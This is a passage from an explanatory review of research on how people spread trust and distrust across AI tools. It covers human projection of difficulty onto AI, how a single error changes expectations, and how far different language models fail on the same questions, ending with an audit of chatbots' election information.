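In another part of the game, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers of its two agents and then made a final choice. Players failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of 998 opportunities, and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of 666. These low error rates show that the players used advice well, but they may have done so without telling the agents apart, because a quiz player can often recognize a correct answer whichever agent suggested it.

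An agent's reputation seems to have mattered little at this stage. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons players gave when they revised an answer. The most common were that both agents agreed (about 55%) and that the players' own knowledge supported the answer (about 35%). Players cited an agent's reputation in only about 2% of cases.

The players were much worse at choosing between agents when one of them confirmed their team's mistake. In 31 cases, one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one, and the team kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the correct answer 27% of the time at first and 75% after practice. They may have learned which agent to believe, but they could also have become better at judging the agents' explanations.

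The draft is good evidence that people can rank AI agents by quality after a few rounds. It does not show that they judged each agent independently, because a team that lost some trust in every agent after one agent's mistake could still have ranked them correctly. To test this, Gor and colleagues would have needed to ask players how accurate they expected each agent to be, before and after a different agent failed.

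### Feedback on each tool

People need to know which tool was wrong to judge each one separately, so quick feedback should help. Experiments suggest that it does, but not enough to stop distrust from spreading. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, gave people four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but participants still largely treated the aids as one unit.

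Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied people who supervised several drones. According to Lopez and colleagues, feedback on each drone's performance stopped participants from trusting all the drones equally, but one unreliable drone still lowered their trust in the reliable ones.

These experiments tested the effect of feedback but did not test how soon it must come. Delays probably make it harder for people to judge each tool separately. For example, a lawyer who learns weeks later that a citation was false may not remember which of three chatbots supplied it.

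### Visible boundaries between tools

Making tools look different does not seem to be enough to get people to judge them separately. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which some participants worked with four similar drones and others with four that differed in color, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups. Participants probably noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as another drone.

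Lopez and colleagues tried to create a stronger boundary by giving each tool its own name and voice. Their 82 student participants adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant that controlled all four rooms, and the other half had a different assistant in each room. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Over the next 48, the living room's lights responded correctly only 60% of the time, while the other rooms' lights still worked perfectly. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

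| Assistants | Lights | Trust after 12 perfect rounds | Trust after the living room's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice | Other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | Living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices | Other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

Trust in the other rooms changed with one voice but did not change significantly with four. Lopez and colleagues take the change as a sign of system-wide trust, and conclude that separate voices encouraged people to judge each room separately.

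However, students trusted the other rooms more when there was one voice than when there were four. If they had held the living room's failures against the whole system, their trust should have been lower. Students with one voice also distinguished more sharply between good and bad rooms, with a gap of 44 points compared with 18 for students with four voices. Their higher trust in the other rooms was also more accurate, because those rooms worked perfectly.

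Lopez and colleagues say these students may simply have been learning how reliable the other rooms were, but think the students were more likely reacting to the living room's failures. A comparison group whose lights all kept working could have helped to settle this. If that group's trust had risen to 65 with either kind of assistant, the flat ratings in the four-voice group would suggest that the living room's failures had held back trust in the other rooms.

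The students' behavior doesn't show that the voices helped either. Overall, after the failures began, they used the automatic lighting less in the living room and more in the other rooms. The number of voices did not significantly change this pattern. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people can separate one faulty function from others, even when the functions share one voice, but weak evidence that they need visible boundaries to do so.

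### Practice, expertise and time to think

Repeated use may explain why the pasteurization studies found more separation than the gauge studies. Lopez and colleagues note that most experiments on trust in several components last less than an hour. They identify only three that ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray, and all three found some evidence of component-specific trust.

Practice may not explain that pattern, because the studies differed in other ways too. In particular, the parts of a pasteurization plant are easier to tell apart than eight similar gauges. Muir and Moray also found that, with a few exceptions, operators' trust changed very little with experience. Lopez and colleagues say the effect of longer exposure has not been tested.

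PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that expertise can limit the spread of distrust. Rice and colleagues had suggested that trained pilots might respond differently from the members of the public they surveyed.

Expertise in a subject may help for a different reason than expertise with a tool. The quiz players started out knowing a lot about quiz questions but nothing about the agents. Their knowledge helped them see which agent was wrong and so track each one's record separately. A lawyer could do the same with several chatbots' answers about familiar law.

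People may also need time to judge each tool separately. Lopez and colleagues suggest that time pressure and heavy workloads push people to trust or reject a whole system at once. Their student participants had an easy task, no deadline and the option of doing everything by hand. This could explain why they separated the rooms so clearly, but the researchers did not vary the workload. A heavy workload can't be the only reason distrust spreads, because Rice and Geels found that it spread even when participants had no drone to fly.

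## The view that people judge AI by what is easy or hard for humans

On this view, people judge AI by human standards of difficulty, so a mistake that few people would make lowers their trust more than a mistake on a hard task. In a law office, checking that a court decision exists is a job for a trainee. A lawyer who sees a chatbot invent one may decide that it can't be trusted with harder work either, such as drafting a contract. Another who sees it answer a difficult tax question correctly may assume that its citations are sound.

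Human projection is Dreyfuss and Raux's term for assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. Other views differ over which tasks, products or companies a failure counts against. Human projection is about how much a particular failure counts, so it could be true alongside any of them.

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones. Anyone who can solve a differential equation, for example, can almost certainly add two fractions. This is less true of AI systems. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier".

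### A single scale of ability

Dreyfuss and Raux's model of how people learn about AI has two parts. First, people treat skill in a field such as math as a single ability. The more of it someone has, the more likely they are to solve any given problem, and the harder the problem, the less likely anyone is to solve it. Test designers make the same assumptions when they score students' exams. Second, people judge how hard a problem is for AI partly by how hard it is for humans:

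perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for AI

λ (lambda) stands for the degree of projection. It runs from 0, where a person sees correctly which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, where they assume the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

Suppose a math system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak system solves 80% and 20%. Before seeing any answers, a user should expect the system to solve 40% of hard problems. The table shows how one answer should change that expectation.

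| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| It fails an easy problem | 9% | 24% |
| It fails a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| It solves an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| It solves a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

Failing an easy problem is especially damaging to an AI system's perceived ability because weak systems fail easy problems ten times as often as strong ones (20% against 2%), but fail hard problems only twice as often (80% against 40%). Solving an easy problem is little evidence of ability, since weak and strong systems both usually do it.

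This reasoning is correct if the AI finds the same problems hard as people do. But if even a strong AI fails equally often on problems that are easy and hard for people, failing an easy one is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, and a user who reasons this way will lose too much confidence after seeing the AI fail an easy problem.

### ChatGPT and school math

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international math test whose questions range from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong in an online test. They then gave each problem once to the version of ChatGPT 3.5 available in August 2023. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people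 found a problem was almost useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

Researchers asked 911 participants to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them, with a small bonus for accuracy. The estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest. The average estimate, 80%, nearly matched ChatGPT's actual success rate, but participants trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

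Another 222 participants predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. Their estimates fell from 85% to 30% as difficulty rose, about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. The difference could mean that people only partly apply human standards to AI, or it could reflect participants' belief that ChatGPT was better at math than most people, since a better mathematician's accuracy should fall less on hard problems. To account for that belief, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans. Their estimates fell about as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT.

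The researchers also tested how people react to a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and gave a new estimate. The results imply that failing an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. Solving a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

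Both differences fit the model, but the first is small for a model in which easy mistakes are so harmful. This may be because participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem. Those who saw ChatGPT fail another hard problem could have lowered their estimate because the two problems were similar, whatever they thought of its general ability. This would partly hide the extra damage that an easy failure does to people's view of that ability.

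The experiment used a version of ChatGPT that is long outdated. Current models would probably solve nearly all of these school problems, so its steady 82% is a poor guide to their performance. The results are more useful as evidence about people, though people's expectations may also have changed as they gained experience with AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection a bias, because someone who knows nothing about how an AI system works needs a starting point, and human performance is familiar. Learning about each kind of problem separately would avoid false assumptions but require much more evidence. How well projection works depends on how closely the AI's difficulties match those of humans.

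### All or nothing

If people believe in a single scale of ability, they should tend to use AI either for everything or for nothing. To show why, Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a firm that assigns easy and hard tasks to either people or an AI. The firm knows how good people are and learns about the AI from the tasks it gives the AI. It fully projects human difficulty onto the AI (λ = 1), however much evidence it sees.

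Suppose people solve 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. A firm should use people for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones. But if it does, it sees the AI beat people by a wide margin on the hard tasks and concludes that the AI is more capable. By a standard formula for scoring tests, anyone who solves 66% of these hard tasks should solve about 96% of the easy ones. The firm therefore gives the AI the easy tasks as well.

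The AI then solves only 66% of the easy tasks, which should make the firm reconsider. But because the firm believes in a single scale, it looks for the one level of ability that best fits both results. By the same formula, that level implies success rates of about 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Both rates are higher than people's, so the firm keeps using the AI for everything.

If the firm had started by using the AI only for easy tasks, it would have seen the AI do worse than people, concluded that the AI had less ability, and stopped using it for any task. It would then have received no more evidence that could change its mind. In this model, a firm never settles on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable.

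### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less if the AI seemed less human. They tested this in August 2024 with two sets of math problems that had the same success rates as the firm's tasks. For 59 participants, they called the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo, and made its sample answers appear gradually, as if someone were typing. For another 58, they described the AI as a "black box" and avoided wording that suggested a person.

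Participants first assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random person or the AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Finally, they decided who should solve ten problems of each type. Of those who had worked with Morgan, 34% used the AI for both types, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, which was to use the AI only for the hard problems, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

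Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that would make this mistake likely, so the 34% figure does not show how common it is in general. The theory predicts that nobody would have divided the work if everyone projected fully and had seen enough evidence to settle on a choice, but more than half of participants did divide it, even with Morgan. Projection therefore looks like a tendency that some people overcome after a few dozen answers.

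The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which alone could have stopped some of them from using it for everything. But after the researchers adjusted for those expectations, the gap between the groups was still about 20 percentage points. Participants' final estimates of the AI's success give more direct evidence that projection was weaker in the black-box group. In that group, estimates for easy problems were unrelated to estimates for hard ones. The two were more closely linked in the Morgan group, as they would be if participants were thinking of a single ability.

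The groups were small, but the researchers had earlier run almost the same experiment with 309 people, and there too fewer people used the black box for everything. But they were no more likely to choose the best division of work, perhaps because many had misjudged which set of problems people would find harder. In the second experiment, the researchers labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

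Morgan differed from the black box in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name, the logo or the wording mattered most. The phrase "black box" may also have led people to expect unpredictable behavior. A vendor might get much of the same benefit by keeping its chatbot's name and telling users that the chatbot's mistakes don't follow human patterns.

Srinivasan and Abi found that a human name made people blame a company more for its algorithm's error. Morgan's human-like presentation instead led people to rely on the AI for work it did badly. Making an AI seem human may therefore lead people to judge its vendor more harshly after some failures and trust the AI too much after some successes.

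### Strange answers about parenting

People may also project onto AI their sense of which mistakes are understandable. Someone who asks a friend for the best brand of car seat might forgive a reply about whether to install it in the front or the back, but a reply about the best brand of baby food would make them wonder whether the friend was listening.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey uses a language model, but it matches each question to one from a prepared set and gives an answer that the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers collected pairs of real failures in which users had asked the same thing in different words. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand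 the question in the same way. The researchers chose five pairs in which the answers were about equally useless but one was much stranger than the other.

They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more understandable failures and half saw the stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but by 75% more among those who saw the stranger failures. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more understandable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones.

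Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) asked Dewey a question. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045), but a few people acting differently could have changed the result, so the difference in use is less well established than the difference in interest.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so they had no reason to rate its quality differently except that they had seen different samples of its mistakes. Strange mistakes could still be informative in general. A chatbot that often confuses car seats with baby food might be worse than one that confuses car seats with their installation. To find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots to see whether those with stranger mistakes also make more mistakes.

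### Which questions seem related

A single scale of ability can't explain all of people's expectations, because people don't expect a good mathematician to know Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied which questions people see as related. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, revealed whether it had answered another question correctly, and then asked for a new estimate. The survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two sets of AI tests, covering subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

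When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually did not change their estimates, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of these as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgments. Because the survey favored these pairs, the data can't show how often people generalize in everyday use, but they do show when people are likely to.

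People generalized in consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simpler model given only whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. Much of what makes questions seem related is therefore their content. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a TV sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic.

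Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalize between subjects when they think both depend on the same ability. We expect someone who is good at math to be good at physics, so when an AI succeeds or fails at one, we expect it to do the same at the other. We have no such expectation about math and literature.

These results seem to conflict with the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people applied some of what they learned about an assistant's grammar to its travel planning. The small effect of each answer may explain the difference. People in that experiment learned slowly and carried over perhaps a third of what they learned, so one wrong answer might lower their estimate for an unrelated task by only about one point. Someone asked for a percentage after one answer would probably report no change, but ten answers could have a noticeable effect.

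Difficulty seems to matter as well as subject. BERT predicted that people judging whether a model could handle complex chemistry would give little weight to a right answer to a basic question about color, but would be more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer. One participant explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Human projection predicts this pattern, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such examples do not hold for every pair of questions.

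In a smaller test on high-school chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict human and AI answers without telling them which were which. People's predictions were more accurate for humans. When they were confident that an answer would be right, human answers were right more often than a language model's. That would make sense if people were using rules they had learned from other people. But the test covered only two subjects, and the human answers came from 15 people.

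### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how these expectations can make a more capable model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems will probably trust it with all three subjects, including the one it can't do.

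Suppose there are 100 questions in each of three subjects. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user gives the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is still the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, but the user would have been better off with the weaker model if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

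The researchers tested whether real models have this problem, using eight models that ranged from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The researchers used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in each model's answers, then scored how well that confidence matched the results. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca the worst (0.466) when right and wrong answers counted equally. But when the scoring represented a user who would rely on an answer only if at least 99% sure of it, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379).

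The reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% setting, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong, and the researchers adjusted for their number, so GPT-4 got almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores roughly mean that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's a 61% chance. This tiny gap comes from estimated beliefs rather than from people using the models.

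The estimation method also suggests a simple reason for the gap. People in the survey did not know which model they were judging, so a model could influence their expectations only through its first answer. GPT-4 got more of these first answers right, so people had more confidence in its later answers, including some that were wrong. The same could happen with any model that improves faster than users learn where it still fails. The results are good evidence that people can be overconfident in capable models, but weak evidence that they would have been better off with Alpaca.

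### Mistakes that people don't notice

People may also think worse of a system that fails on easy tasks because they notice more of its mistakes. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 participants the output of invented programs that sorted sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the programs were right 73% of the time. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as a request for "lots of pockets and a hood", another on difficult ones, and the third on sentences that could have described either product. The easier the sentences a program got wrong, the less accurate participants thought it was.

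Participants had to decide for themselves whether each label was right, and the researchers expected them to miss more mistakes on difficult sentences. In support of this explanation, people rated a perfect program as less accurate when some of its sentences were ambiguous than when all were clear, so they must have taken some correct labels for mistakes. The math experiments avoided this problem because Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was right. But both effects probably occur in ordinary use. A lawyer can easily see that a chatbot has misspelled a client's name, but may never discover that it has misread a statute.

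### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Partly because of this earlier research, Anthis and colleagues expected people to pay less for an AI tool that had failed on simple diagrams than for one that had failed on complex ones. But in their 2026 bidding experiment, the kind of diagram made no significant difference to bids (23 cents after errors on simple diagrams, 25 cents after errors on complex ones), although the number of errors did.

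The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it does not rule out one as large as the effect of seeing two extra errors. Seeing three errors instead of one lowered bids by 3 cents. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, errors on simple diagrams could have lowered bids by up to about 4 cents more than errors on complex ones.

The diagrams may also have differed too little in difficulty. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and an extra connection, such as a fork. A person could draw any of them with some patience. In the math experiment, about 9% of people missed the easy problems that ChatGPT failed, while about 77% missed the hard ones. Failing a problem that almost everyone can solve may seem much more foolish than leaving a box out of a small diagram.

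Changes in people's expectations can also be harder to see in the bids than in the math experiment, where participants estimated the chance of success on one particular problem. The bids were for new diagrams that ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for the complex ones without much changing their average bid. Someone who ignored difficulty could have the same average. Looking at the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether people took difficulty into account.

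It was also unusually easy to learn where the diagram tool failed. Participants saw its attempts in order of difficulty, either from simple to complex or the reverse, with all the errors at one end, and then saw a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind if an AI tool makes errors unlike a human's, as long as they can tell when to expect them. People rely on calculators, for example, because they know exactly what a calculator can do, even though it is nothing like a person.

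The parents who judged Dewey had no such pattern to learn from, because they saw only two failures, on unrelated questions. Morgan's users saw many more answers, but its success rate was the same for both types of problem, so they had to compare it with people's success rate on each type to work out where to use Morgan. If clear patterns explain the difference, human projection should have the most influence when people have seen only a few scattered errors, as is usual for someone trying a new chatbot.

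Anthis and colleagues propose a direct test of this idea. Some participants would see errors that depend on something obvious, such as the size of the diagram, while others would see errors that occur at random or depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels. The researchers expect the unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on simple tasks do. If they are right, a vendor could limit the damage from a foolish-looking mistake by explaining when it happens.

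### Experience with AI

People who know more about AI may have learned not to judge it by human standards. Anthis and colleagues found some evidence for this when they divided participants by how often they read or watched anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never did, people who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than people who saw five on complex ones. The other participants showed no such difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated, but it fits Dreyfuss and Raux's suggestion that people fall back on human standards when they know little about an AI system.

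Better models won't necessarily make human difficulty a more reliable guide to AI mistakes. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, compared language models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models had more trouble than people did when the answer was a number or had no Wikipedia entry. Users who went by how hard the questions felt would probably miss this pattern, which could help them predict some of the models' mistakes.

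Models also seem to be poor at judging what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that they misjudged which exam questions students would find hard, and that larger models were not reliably better. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the students' results. This finding is about models' estimates of difficulty rather than their own errors, but it suggests that users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them which of its mistakes a person would also have made. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces the mismatch between people and AI to specific abilities that people use and current AI lacks, such as keeping track of one's own thinking. It concludes that our intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark".

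Nobody seems to have repeated Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, or the survey by Vafa and colleagues, with current models. The diagram experiment is the closest recent test, but its errors were planted, so it doesn't show how people react to the mistakes today's models actually make. Those mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot than the ones ChatGPT made in 2023. A foolish error from an otherwise excellent model could then shock users more, or they could have seen enough such errors not to be bothered.

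## How far AI systems really fail together

Researchers have given many models the same questions to measure how closely their failures are linked. To use these results to judge how well users generalize from failures, we also need to know how much one model's error should change what someone expects of another.

### One error, two models

A lawyer is choosing between two models, A and B, to find precedents. The lawyer thinks each is equally likely to get 2% or 20% of its citations wrong, so the expected error rate is 11% for both. Model A then invents a case. A model with the 20% error rate is ten times as likely to do this as one with the 2% rate, so the chance that A has the higher rate rises from 50% to 91%, and its expected error rate rises to 18.4%.

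The correlation between two models' reliability determines how much users should raise their expected error rate for model B after learning that model A is unreliable. If the correlation is 0, A's unreliability is no evidence about B, and if it is 1, B is unreliable whenever A is.

| Correlation between the models' reliability | Chance that B is unreliable if A is | B's expected error rate after A's error |
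|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 18.4% |

At a correlation of 0.6, B's expected error rate rises by 4.4 points, which is 60% of the 7.4-point rise for A. In this example, the share of A's rise that should carry over to B always equals the correlation.

The share is smaller if the lawyer already knows B well. For a single error, the general rule is:

share that should pass to B = correlation × (uncertainty about B ÷ uncertainty about A)

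Uncertainty here means the standard deviation of the error rates the lawyer thinks possible. If months of use have convinced the lawyer that B's error rate is either 8% or 14%, the lawyer is only a third as uncertain about B as about A. At a correlation of 0.6, only 20% of the update about A should then carry over to B, raising B's expected error rate from 11% to 12.5%.

The correlation also depends on what the user knows. Part of the lawyer's uncertainty is about how well any current AI can cite cases, which affects A and B alike. The rest is about how each model compares with its competitors. If the shared part makes up 60% of the variance (the standard deviation squared), the correlation is 0.6. Someone with little idea of what any chatbot can do should therefore generalize more from A's error than an expert who already knows roughly how often chatbots invent cases.

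### Wrong on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers: Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

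Sharing a vendor raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. A user who switches from one leading model to another may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

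Users also can't always tell which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because many exams include tempting wrong answers that two students who had never met would often both choose. Some models also favor certain answer letters, whatever the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in 24 models' errors after overall skill, but that result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference therefore probably explains little of the agreement among hundreds of models.

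Models newer than those on the two leaderboards still tend to fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine vendors, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. For models from the same vendor, it was slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40.

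These correlations measure whether two models fail on the same questions, but the lawyer needed to know whether B is more likely to be unreliable if A is. If two models each get 11% of questions wrong and A gets a particular question wrong, the chance that B gets it wrong too is 11% + (correlation × 89%), or 45–52% at the correlations Chen found between vendors. The lawyer who sees A invent a case should therefore be very wary of asking B the same question, but only moderately more doubtful about B's other citations. Even if the two models' reliability were perfectly correlated, B's expected error rate on those other citations would be only 18.4%.

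Shared errors also make agreement between two models weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the two models erred independently and chose among three wrong options at random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.46 and the 60% agreement on wrong answers from Helm, it would be wrong about 4% of the time, which is still better than the 11% for one model alone. Comparing two models' answers may catch invented cases more easily than wrong multiple-choice answers, because two models that each make up a case would probably give it different names.

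Chen also tested a larger group of 67 models from 21 vendors on competition math. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A few of these problems may have a mistaken answer key, in which case correct answers would be marked wrong.

The same research also found large differences between models. On the harder test, the best of the 15 models got 85% of the questions right, but for 97% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. So another model had the correct answer for four out of five of the best model's mistakes. But it is hard to know which model to believe, and software that tried to pick the right model for each question gained almost nothing over always using the best one.

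Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by choosing models that wrote in different ways. They compared the writing of 38 models from 20 vendors, then selected groups of five whose writing differed as much as possible. When each group voted on test questions, the majority was wrong on 11.4 questions per 100, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They think the gain was modest partly because the available models varied so little.

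Models share errors in law too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, but weaker models may also have outvoted the best one.

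On obscure subjects, models may have learned the same misconceptions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four got the same 172 wrong. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about half the time, as often as if it were guessing, to produce that much overlap.

Models' forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability. But this also applies to people, so it can't fully explain the gap unless the models'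 questions had more surprising outcomes.

### Models built on one base

Companies often build a model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Products from different vendors may therefore share a base model, and a weakness in that model may affect all of them.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, tested how far a base model's quality carries over to the models built on it. They fine-tuned eight language models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four text classification tasks. Base models that did well after fine-tuning at judging the tone of financial news also tended to do well at judging the tone of financial tweets and identifying emotions in Twitter messages. The link was weaker for sorting news articles by topic, a less similar task.

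This is closer to the correlation in the lawyer's calculation because it concerns overall error rates rather than errors on particular questions. It suggests that someone who sees a fine-tuned model fail should expect less of other models with the same base, especially for similar work. But eight base models are too few for a precise estimate, and Li and colleagues deliberately used small training samples rather than making each model as accurate as possible.

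A short calculation in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows why a shared base makes joint failure more likely. Let q be the chance that a model built on a particular base gets a question wrong. If k models share one randomly chosen base, the chance that all of them are wrong is the average of qᵏ over the possible bases. If each has its own base, it is the average of q, raised to the power k. The first figure is never smaller than the second:

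average of qᵏ ≥ (average of q)ᵏ

With the lawyer's numbers, q is 2% for half of the bases and 20% for the other half. Two models that share a base are both wrong 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for two models with separate bases. According to the paper, repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a blind spot that comes from the base. A user should therefore be cautious about assuming that a vendor has fixed such a fault by fine-tuning the same base again.

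Similar models don't share every fault. *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026) searched for inputs that exposed bias in five models. The same inputs exposed over 94% of the bias in three closely related classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The models that generate text shared only nine such inputs, despite their similar training and size.

### Error rates by vendor

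Models that make some of the same mistakes can still make them at very different rates. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI tools before that year's US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the tools' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven tools gave the same number of answers, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features) would average about 7%.

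A voter who catches Claude giving a wrong deadline would over-generalize by concluding that every chatbot gets a third of such answers wrong. But if the voter switched to ChatGPT and stopped checking, one in ten answers would still be wrong or outdated.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how far a voter should generalize from one vendor's chatbot to another's. If the other four tools each had an error rate of about 7%, the standard deviation across all seven would be about 10 percentage points. If the voter is equally uncertain about chatbots' average error rate on such questions, half of the total variance is shared, so about half of what the voter learns about one chatbot should apply to another.

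McQue (2026) covered the findings for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned part of the test. The researchers had done some of their work through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

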